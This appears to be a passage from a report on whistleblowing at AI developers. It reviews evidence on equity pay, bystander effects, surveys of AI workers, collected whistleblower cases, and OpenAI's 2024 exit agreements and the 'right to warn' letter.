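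Call and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing each company's grants with its own grants in years without a violation. This accounts for lasting differences, such as a software company that has always paid in options, but not for a burst of growth that coincided with the false accounts. The averages also suggest that much of the difference existed before the misreporting. Misreporting companies granted 0.87 percentage points more than the comparison group during the misreporting, but they had already granted 0.55 points more beforehand, if the comparison group's average was about the same in those years.

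Their other test is more persuasive because it compares only companies accused of misreporting. Companies where an employee had blown the whistle to a regulator or the press had granted options worth an average of 1.37 per cent of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44 per cent at companies where nobody had. The averages for all options held by staff, including those from earlier years, were 3.47 and 6.14 per cent.

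Growth alone could make whistleblowers rarer, though it isn't obvious why. One possible reason is that new employees may not know what the company's normal accounts look like. Size could matter even more. A company with 100,000 employees has many more potential whistleblowers than one with 2,000. If large, mature companies also grant a smaller percentage of their shares each year, raw averages like these would link smaller option grants to more whistleblowers even if options had no effect on whether employees report.

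*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls its evidence "circumstantial" because the researchers couldn't observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, finds the evidence "puzzling in several respects" and asks for more research to rule out other explanations. Fortune (2017) was less cautious, describing the option grants as a tactic that "seems to work".

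The paper makes a claim about what managers intended, with the rise in grants as evidence, and a claim about how employees behaved, with the shortage of whistleblowers as evidence. The second matters more for AI developers, because a developer that gives researchers equity only to stop a rival from hiring them could still end up with staff who are less likely to report wrongdoing.

The study also covers only external reports. If an employee with a large stake had gone to the finance director, and the company had quietly corrected its accounts, she wouldn't count as a whistleblower. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that stock might encourage people to report, since shareholders do better in the long run if someone stops a fraud early. Dyck and colleagues had tested a similar idea by grouping employees at companies with large average option holdings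 together with shareholders, auditors and analysts, as people with a financial reason to watch the company. This grouping didn't help to explain who exposed frauds. Call and colleagues' cases also mostly predate the SEC's reward programme for accounting fraud, which began in August 2011, so few of the employees could weigh a large SEC reward against their options.

Later work has mostly examined company accounts rather than whistleblowing, so it extends the study without replicating it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western summarise their finding that when ordinary staff receive more options, companies do more to make their results look better. Staff seem to do this by, for example, giving customers overly generous credit or producing more goods than the company needs, rather than by changing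 accounting judgments. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person's work has more effect on the share price, and weaker where the board was more independent. The researchers add that the extra effort options encourage may benefit the company more than this behaviour harms it.

In *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (2022), Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues studied the staff who prepare company accounts. They found that these employees' incentives were more strongly related to the quality of the accounts at companies whose senior executives had stronger incentives to misreport.

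Together, these studies give good reason to suspect that a large equity stake makes some employees less willing to report wrongdoing outside the company, but they don't give a usable estimate of how many. They also can't show what would happen if a developer still granted equity but changed the terms, for instance by letting staff keep their shares after a dismissal.

### Two figures from the AI debate

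Campaigners for better reporting channels at AI developers often point out that about three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to raise their concern inside the company. That figure is plausible. Iwasaki cites a higher one, 83 per cent, but it includes people who merely understood that their company already knew about the problem.

It's fair to conclude from this that most successful SEC whistleblowers didn't go behind their employer's back. But only a tiny share of people who send tips to the SEC win awards, and the rest may have behaved differently. The figure also can't show how well internal channels work. If 1,000 employees raise a concern internally and their companies fix 900 of the problems, those 900 have little reason to contact the SEC, so the award winners come disproportionately from the other 100.

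The second figure seems to point the other way. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI adds that raising a concern internally "may actually increase that risk".

The 90 per cent figure can't support this unless we also know how many people reported each way. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing, 950 to the company and 50 to the government. The companies retaliate against 10 per cent of the internal reporters (95 people) and 20 per cent of the external reporters (10 people). Internal reporters account for 95 of the 105 cases, or just over 90 per cent, even though reporting to the government was twice as likely to lead to retaliation.

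If internal reporters make up exactly 90 per cent of the cases, there are nine internal cases for every external one. The relative risk is nine divided by the number of internal reporters per external reporter.

| Share of all reporters who went to the company | Risk of internal reporting compared with external |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half |
| 99% | About one eleventh |

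So internal reporting is riskier only if fewer than 90 per cent of reporters use it. Nobody has counted all reporters, but the true share could well be higher. Even among the employees in Iwasaki's paper who sued on the government's behalf, about nine in ten had gone to the company first. Including people who told a manager and went no further would raise the share. If the true share is above 90 per cent, the Kohn figure is evidence that internal reporting is the safer choice.

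That conclusion would also be shaky. Many people report internally and then externally, and someone has to decide which group to count them in. Retaliation cases are legal claims, so they leave out people who didn't sue or whom the law didn't cover. External reporters may also suffer less retaliation because they stayed anonymous or had already left the company.

Internal reporting still isn't safe, and AIWI's advice to see a lawyer before raising a serious concern doesn't depend on the comparison. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82 per cent of the employees who gave their names (about 14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. All of these cases involved large public scandals. An employee who asks her manager about an odd test result probably faces a much smaller risk, but these records can't show how much smaller.

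### From fraud to dangerous models

The finding most likely to hold at AI developers is that people often discover problems in the course of their ordinary work. An engineer who reviews training logs every day can notice a strange result with almost no extra effort, while a regulator would have to know which logs to ask for. This doesn't mean every engineer should see every log, because the 15 percentage points in Dyck and colleagues' study come from people who already understood the business they were looking at. An accountant with access to virology tests would add very little to detection.

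The findings on stock need more adjustment before they apply to AI developers. Exposing a fraud lowers the share price because investors learn that past profits were false. A safety warning may lower it by delaying a launch, even though the company has lied to nobody. Private developers also have no daily share price. Some AI researchers hold far more equity than the ordinary staff in these studies did, which could make the effect on them larger. The effect could also be smaller, because someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose her job.

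Fraud is also easier to recognise after the event, because investigators can compare the accounts with the bank statements. When a model gives fourteen dangerous answers out of forty and the company delays the release, nobody can observe the harm that the delay prevented. If the company releases the model and nothing happens, the tester may have been wrong, or users may have been lucky. A researcher who collected AI disasters in the way Dyck and colleagues collected frauds would find warnings that failed to prevent a disaster, but hardly any that succeeded.

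Developers could fill part of this gap with their own records. For each safety concern, a company could record when someone first raised it, how many people had access to the evidence at the time, whether the launch plan changed, and whether the person who raised it still worked there a year later. The company could then give wider access to such evidence on some randomly chosen projects and check whether people raised concerns earlier on those projects, and how many of those concerns experts later judged to be right.

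## Why people speak or stay silent: experiments, surveys and collected cases

Nobody appears to have run a trial like that at an AI developer. Psychologists and economists have run simpler ones, mostly with students. Because the researchers decide who faces which conditions, they can tell what made people speak or stay silent, but the participants have little at stake. Surveys and collections of whistleblower cases cover real workplaces, but they make it much harder to identify causes.

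### Other people in the room

The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people act less often when others know about the same problem. Darley and Latané tested a similar idea with students at New York University in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Each student sat alone and talked to others over an intercom, until one of the speakers, who was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought four others were.

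The other listeners were recordings too, so the experiment didn't show how a real group of five would have done. But if five people each act independently with a probability of 31 per cent, the chance that at least one acts is 84 per cent. For two people at 62 per cent each, it is 86 per cent. Someone in a larger group would therefore have been about as likely to act as a single student, because the extra listeners would almost exactly have made up for each one's lower chance of acting.

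Groups did far worse in another experiment by the same two psychologists, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it within six minutes. If students in groups of three had been as likely to report it, somebody would have done so in 98 per cent of the groups, but somebody did in only three of the eight groups. When the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, one student in ten reported it.

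The students in the smoke, unlike those on the intercom, could see how others were reacting. The two people with them seemed calm, and many decided the smoke was steam or something equally harmless. A strange test result is closer to the smoke than to the seizure, because it may have an innocent explanation. If twelve people look at the tester's fourteen dangerous answers in a launch meeting and nobody frowns, each may conclude that the others know something reassuring. A company could avoid some of this by asking people to write down their doubts before they hear anyone else's.

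These were small experiments, and crowds in public places seem to do better. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and somebody was more likely to do so when more people were present. However, a street fight is easy to recognize, so the case for wide access is strongest when the result is also easy to understand. A company can help by adding a sentence on what the safety framework allows and by how much the model exceeded it.

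### Rewards and shared bonuses

Experiments generally support paying whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier that found financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) found that offering employees money to report illegal conduct at work sometimes made them less willing to report it. The study described such conduct to more than 2,000 employees and varied whether the law offered a reward, protected them from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, or penalized silence. In the cases where the reward backfired, money displaced the moral motive, a problem that would matter most for a scheme that pays small sums for reporting things that most staff already find alarming. But the employees only had to say what they would do, so they gave up no real money by turning down the reward.

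Most AI developers don't pay staff to report problems, but they do tie pay to the company's success, which could affect what staff report even if nobody is afraid. Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Incentives for Dishonesty*, an experiment with internal auditors, who check their own company's accounts and controls. The auditors reported less honestly when they shared in a collective reward.

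This result is worrying because auditors are supposed to be independent, and nobody in the experiment faced an angry manager or the threat of dismissal. At an AI developer, a tester whose bonus depends on the launch might sincerely come to see fourteen bad answers as a flaw in the test. A rule against retaliation would not prevent that. However, the experiment measured misreporting for modest sums, not silence about a danger to the public, and a researcher who slightly distorts a performance figure might still speak up about a virus.

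### More reports from better teams

The number of concerns staff raise may be an unreliable measure of whether any of these remedies worked at a developer, although it is the obvious one. Stubben and Welch's data on company hotlines already gave one reason to distrust it, and a study of hospitals gives another.

Amy Edmondson, in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), compared eight nursing units in two hospitals. She expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but their recorded error rates were higher. The rates differed about tenfold between units. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the nurses' written views of their managers then visited the units. He found that staff talked openly about mistakes in the units with high rates and were often afraid of being blamed in those with low rates.

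Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. The study wasn't an experiment, and it covered only eight units. A hospital might send its best managers to units with sicker patients, which give more drugs and so have more chances to make mistakes. But that is less likely to be the full explanation, because the assistant who visited the units found differences in how people talked about errors.

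An AI developer that ranked its teams by the number of safety concerns they raised could end up punishing managers who listen. It could get a better measure by planting faults, much as security departments send staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them. If a company plants twenty false results in each of two teams' dashboards, and one team reports fifteen while the other reports four, the difference can't come from the number of real problems. The second team may have missed the faults or been afraid to mention them, and the company could find out which by privately asking some of its members after the test what they had seen.

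### What people say they would do

Surveys can reach employees who never reported anything, a group missing from almost all other evidence on whistleblowing. But people are bad at predicting whether they would have the courage to speak up.

*To Defy or Not to Defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) compared how people responded to an unethical request with how others said they would respond. A researcher in Amsterdam told 149 students that an experiment on sensory deprivation had badly distressed earlier participants, then asked them to write a statement persuading friends to join it. The students could refuse, and could report him to an ethics committee. About 77 per cent wrote the statement, 14 per cent refused and 9 per cent reported him. The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Almost two thirds said they would report him,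 and fewer than 4 per cent said they would write the statement.

Even if 65 per cent of staff say in a survey that they would report a dangerous model, the true figure could therefore be near 10 per cent. Questions about what people have already done are more reliable, though respondents may still remember their behaviour as better than it was.

AIWI's survey asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up, the channels they know of and how their companies evaluate concerns. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI promises a report. Web and news searches have turned up no survey results so far.

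The design shows how hard it is to survey these people. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI can't check names against a staff list. Instead, it recruits through channels where it can be fairly sure who is answering, asks trivia questions about the industry that only an insider would get right, and checks the answers afterwards for contradictions. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but the same page also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction may be harmless, but it could well put off a frightened employee. People who answer a survey from a whistleblower support group are probably more worried than their colleagues. The results could help identify which obstacles exist, but they will be weaker evidence of how many employees face them.

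The most quoted figure comes from a Movchan Agency poll of AI workers. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82 per cent of respondents had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

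The poll is weaker evidence than its headline makes it appear. It asked about concerns over safety, capability or accuracy, so it would also count a programmer who said nothing when a manager exaggerated how well a chatbot worked. There may have been many such cases, since nearly a quarter of respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. The question also asked whether people had ever kept quiet, and most people who have worked for a few years have probably done so at least once. Without knowing how many people the agency asked, how it found them and whom it counted as an AI worker, nobody can apply the 82 per cent figure to staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

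The answers about equity are still worth some attention because hardly anyone else has asked about it. If the 40 per cent refers to those who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had done so at least partly to protect their equity. Respondents cited equity and reputation almost equally often, but a poll like this can't measure how much either matters.

Two surveys of other workplaces produced much lower figures, mainly because they asked different questions. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) covered more than 1,000 Americans. Of these, 22 per cent had seen unethical or illegal conduct at work, and a third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. That third seems to include people who had never seen misconduct, so it doesn't mean that a third of witnesses stayed silent. More than 40 per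 cent didn't know that government whistleblower programmes offer confidentiality, legal protection and rewards. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in showing that they need help.

The other survey covered 2,400 executives and employees at companies that use AI. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation, while 90 per cent of executives believed that staff were comfortable raising concerns. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because if 70 per cent of employees feel safe, executives who say that staff are comfortable are right about most of them. But a company needs to hear from the particular person who saw the problem, and on these figures there would be a three in ten chance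 that this person is afraid to report it.

Reporters have had better access to AI developers than pollsters have. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted a colleague who wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The story drew on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies, and six people said some workers had begun urging top executives to pause development until safeguards improved.

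A dozen people who agree to talk to a newspaper are not a representative sample. But the story suggests that people can stay silent in public while talking a great deal with colleagues, and that one person's statement can make it easier for others to speak. Coxon and his colleagues were arguing about how fast the industry should move, which outsiders can argue about too. The tester's case is different because people outside the company have never seen the fourteen answers, so they can't raise the alarm about them.

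### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied people known to have spoken up. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, they spent 1.5 to 3 hours reading interviews and news articles, and filled in 58 fields on the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

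At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and about four in five of these employees were executives or mid-level staff. Two thirds or more of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the first reports and at least 83 per cent of the last ones went to someone outside the organisation, so at least ten of the fifteen people who first reported internally made their last report externally.

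Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because Beri and Baker were sure of 17 cases and couldn't rule out retaliation in three more. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent.

The fields on motives and fears are the most interesting. Beri and Baker marked a case as unclear if the sources didn't settle the matter.

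| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Hope of financial gain | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of losing social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |

The 26 moral motives are the 87 per cent that Beri and Baker emphasise. Whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as moral, and Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in which 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives, although they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. Those motives were also self-reported.

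Even if all 26 were sincere, this doesn't show that moral motives make people speak. That would require knowing how many of the colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and said nothing were just as troubled by it. If that share were also 87 per cent, conscience would not explain why only some people spoke. Beri and Baker collected some information about such colleagues and used it to judge motives, but found it too sparse to release.

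The 27 per cent with financial motives is just as hard to interpret. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Since most of the group had no reward to tempt them, the figure does not show that money matters little.

Where the sources settled the question, doubt that anyone would act (12 of 17 cases) was about as common as fear of retaliation (13 of 18). Both shares are probably too high, because journalists are more likely to write about a fear or doubt than about its absence. The figures still give some support to the idea that a company can encourage reports by showing staff what happened to earlier ones. Everyone in the table reported despite their doubts, so it leaves out anyone whom fear or doubt stopped completely.

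Most of these difficulties came from the lists. People get onto a list of notable whistleblowers by becoming famous, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful reports. A random draw from such a list represents famous whistleblowers, not all employees who saw something wrong. Only 13 per cent sought anonymity, for example, but people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. Retaliation may be overrepresented, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a meeting with the compliance office.

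The same filter probably explains why only half of these people reported internally first, compared with roughly three quarters of SEC award winners. A fifth of the cases come from intelligence work, where two of the best-known whistleblowers, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, leaked to WikiLeaks and The Intercept respectively. Like the SEC figure, the sample mostly leaves out problems that organisations fixed after an internal report, so we can't tell from it how often internal reporting fails.

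### Cases from technology companies

AIWI's collection is closer to the subject and covers six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous cases. AIWI started with more than 70 cases that involved AI safety or were major technology cases, then kept those about AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. It used public sources and invited the whistleblowers to review and endorse its accounts, but didn't ask the companies for their side.

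AIWI's headline finding is that all six named cases had an impact on the company. When AIWI announced the collection in April 2026, it described this impact as "some form of company-level change". The finding might encourage an employee who is deciding whether to speak, so it is worth checking against AIWI's own summaries.

| Whistleblower | Company | Route | Change at the company, apart from scrutiny |
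|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "right to warn" group | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | External | None listed |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook | External | None listed |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Internal, then external | Recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Jack Poulson | Google | Internal, then external | End of a censored search engine for China |
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Internal, then external | New internal policies and structures |
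| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Internal, then external | Changes to an image generator |

For Kokotajlo and Haugen, the summaries list only public scrutiny, regulatory scrutiny and an influence on legislation. AIWI reaches 100 per cent because it counts scrutiny as an impact on the company. AIWI could only find cases that had become public, and any case reported in the newspapers brings the company public scrutiny, so this definition almost guaranteed a result of 100 per cent.

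Four of the six cases meet a stricter definition that requires a change to a product or an internal practice, or perhaps five, since OpenAI dropped the exit terms that Kokotajlo had refused to accept. That share is still impressive, but it depends on how the cases reached AIWI. AIWI started from about 70 cases that had, in its words, "helped build awareness among whistleblowers in this industry", and whistleblowers who achieved something are more likely to have raised awareness.

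Suppose 1,000 insiders raise concerns and 100 of them get their company to change something. If journalists write about 30 of those 100 and about 10 of the other 900, a collection of cases drawn from press reports will show a success rate of 75 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Such a collection could also understate the success rate, because journalists rarely hear of problems that a company quietly fixed.

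It is also hard to tell how much each whistleblower contributed to the change. Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google before he resigned, and AIWI lists collective action by employees as part of his case, so Google might have dropped the search engine without him. AIWI says Krupski's safety reports to American regulators contributed to the Tesla recall, but the regulators also had other sources of information about the cars. The change was smaller in Jones's case, where Microsoft updated some of the image generator's safety features but never took it off the market.

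The announcement says that the six tried internal channels first, but the case summaries list two of them as external reports only, and AIWI says elsewhere that a majority tried internal channels first. Four out of six is roughly in line with the figure for SEC award winners, but six cases are too few to estimate a percentage.

The record of what happened to the six people afterwards depends less on AIWI's definitions. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won both of his legal cases, received about £10,000 and remains unemployed. The founders' outcomes offer less reassurance to an unknown tester with a mortgage, who may not have the money and public profile needed to found an organisation.

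### The anonymous cases

AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 16 press stories from March 2025 to February 2026, chosen from 30 cases that AIWI had tracked. All of them rely at least partly on unnamed people. AIWI observes that these 16 outnumber the named cases from nearly a decade, and concludes that anonymous reporting has become far more common. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because it sets a year of news stories against six named people picked from a much longer list.

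Only some of the sixteen cases involve employees who saw something at an AI developer and decided to tell someone. The source for a story about xAI's contract with the Pentagon was a former government contracting official. A story about the use of xAI's chatbot to monitor federal workers relied on people who knew about the government's operations, including federal employees. A story about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics quotes the leaders of non-profit groups by name. AIWI's summary attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

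These stories are better evidence of what insiders worried about than of how reporting works. They include safety tests cut from months to days at OpenAI, and an xAI safety team that had two or three people for most of 2025 and had repeatedly warned management. They can't show how many people had the same information and said nothing. Anonymity did not guarantee safety either, since one story concerns OpenAI's use of its own chatbot to look for leakers. The collection ends before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The three contest their dismissal, and Koch (2026) criticised it in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

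AIWI lists what each story "led to", but some of these consequences probably had other causes. French police raided xAI's offices within days of a Washington Post article about the company's chatbot producing sexual images. Investigators don't usually prepare a raid in a few days, so the investigation probably began before the article appeared. AIWI also lists a fall of about 3 per cent in Meta's share price and the later reorganisation of its AI division as results of a story about a delayed model, but the delay itself could explain both.

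The strongest case concerns a document of about 200 pages in which Meta set out what its chatbots could say, including "sensual" conversations with children. After Reuters published the story in August 2025, Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. The link between the report and the correction is fairly clear, because Meta changed the text that had leaked. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved the document, so a good number of people must have known what it allowed. AIWI lists only one insider for the story, an anonymous employee.

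## Equity and exit agreements: the OpenAI case of 2024 and what followed

OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest public example of how an AI developer can use equity to keep people quiet. It forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI had been using the agreement for years before the press found out about it, so many people had already read it.

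### What departing staff had to sign

Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained and reported on hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company, or they lost their vested equity. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and required employees to keep that agreement confidential, so even telling a friend about it would have broken the contract.

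*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause that made anyone who broke these terms liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", so one critical blog post could in principle have ruined its writer financially. The LessWrong post also described a separate "non-interference" clause as a ban on anything that might hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post now includes his objection.

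In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review it, and a company representative insisted on the original deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and got an email warning that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

A third employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation and told him that without a signature he couldn't take part in future tender offers. This was a weaker threat, since he could still have sold his shares if OpenAI ever listed on a stock exchange. But in 2024 nobody knew when that would happen, and until then he would have had almost no way to sell them.

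The company that holds OpenAI's employee equity had even broader powers. Its incorporation documents allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone OpenAI dismissed, and to decide who could sell in a tender offer.

### From one refusal to an apology

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI by 18 April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He refused to sign the exit agreement. AIWI puts his vested equity at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. Some accounts say he gave the equity up, but OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, even when they didn't sign. He therefore seems to have kept it, though he couldn't have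 known he would when he refused.

Kokotajlo wrote about his decision on LessWrong, and on 17 May Vox published Piper's first report. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

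Piper's second report, on 22 May, made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff to sign the release within 60 days or lose their units (OpenAI's term for its shares). Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

Lawyers draft such documents and chief executives sign many of them, so a signature doesn't prove that an executive read every clause. But these documents gave the company several separate powers over vested equity, and overlooking all of them would have been a serious lapse. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger accusation in a court declaration, saying that Altman had directly lied to employees about what he knew (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a rival, and OpenAI didn't respond directly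 to the accusation.

If Altman was telling the truth, departing staff had been reading this clause for about five years without the chief executive hearing of it. The confidentiality terms may help explain this, because people who had signed couldn't warn their former colleagues.

### What OpenAI withdrew

By 22 May OpenAI had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from the old ones, unless the clauses were mutual. OpenAI told former staff in a memo, which CNBC saw and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes, that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

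One release email told the recipient that OpenAI was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, while another said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. A former employee pointed out in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal force of an email was unclear. Another former employee had permission to criticise the company but apparently not to mention that a ban had ever existed, and wrote to human resources to ask for that permission too.

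OpenAI was vaguer about share sales. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the company still hadn't said whether it would exclude its critics from sales. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law, so other developers could still propose similar terms.

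### Did 500 people sign?

AIWI writes that these practices "had already bound over 500 former OpenAI employees for life", citing the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The post makes a weaker claim. It compiles an incomplete list of former staff and concludes that more than 500 people "may have signed". It adds that most people probably had, because refusing could cost them so much.

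They later removed three people from their list of prominent former staff after learning that none of them had signed. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 explained that the company was a non-profit at the time, so the commenter had no equity and the exit agreement contained no threat to take any. Even if 500 people signed, fewer than 500 stood to lose equity.

The post also reported that only five people had publicly confirmed their release. Piper replied that most people who got the email would have had no reason to announce it. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all later told her that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and hadn't received the email, except people with mutual agreements. OpenAI had been less reliable about contacting those who signed earlier, but it released them if they asked. Hundreds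 of people probably signed, and OpenAI probably released most of them, but nobody outside the company has published an exact count.

### The complaint to the SEC

In a letter of 1 July 2024, "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers urged the SEC to act on a complaint they had recently filed about OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They also asked the SEC to review the company's efforts to fix the problem, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

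The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Because the rule covers threats, OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's equity was only a partial answer.

But the rule doesn't protect criticism in a newspaper, and it wouldn't cover most safety concerns. If the tester in the earlier example reported her model's fourteen dangerous answers to the SEC, the rule would apply only if they pointed to a possible securities violation, such as the company misleading investors about the model's safety.

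*Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story in the Press Herald, reports OpenAI's reply that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The company also said it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents.

Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the revised agreements and for a list of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. That last question matters because an employee who needs the company's permission to contact the SEC can't do so confidentially. Grassley's staff had already asked for records twice in July, and a spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't provided them.

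The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. This isn't strong evidence that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC usually investigates in private and can close a case without a public announcement. It may also have seen less need to act once OpenAI had changed the terms.

### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with four requests to AI developers:

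1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former staff raise concerns with these bodies and the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

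All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier not to take away vested equity, so its current staff may have worried more about their jobs and unvested shares, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. The Decoder reported that the company also had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. These measures met only part of the second request, because the signatories also wanted regulators and an independent organisation to receive concerns.

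The main objection to the letter is that open criticism could expose trade secrets. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections on these grounds. Saunders answers that trade secrets are only part of a company's confidential information. He defines trade secrets and other intellectual property as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. If managers say in a meeting that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this reveals nothing about how to build the AI.

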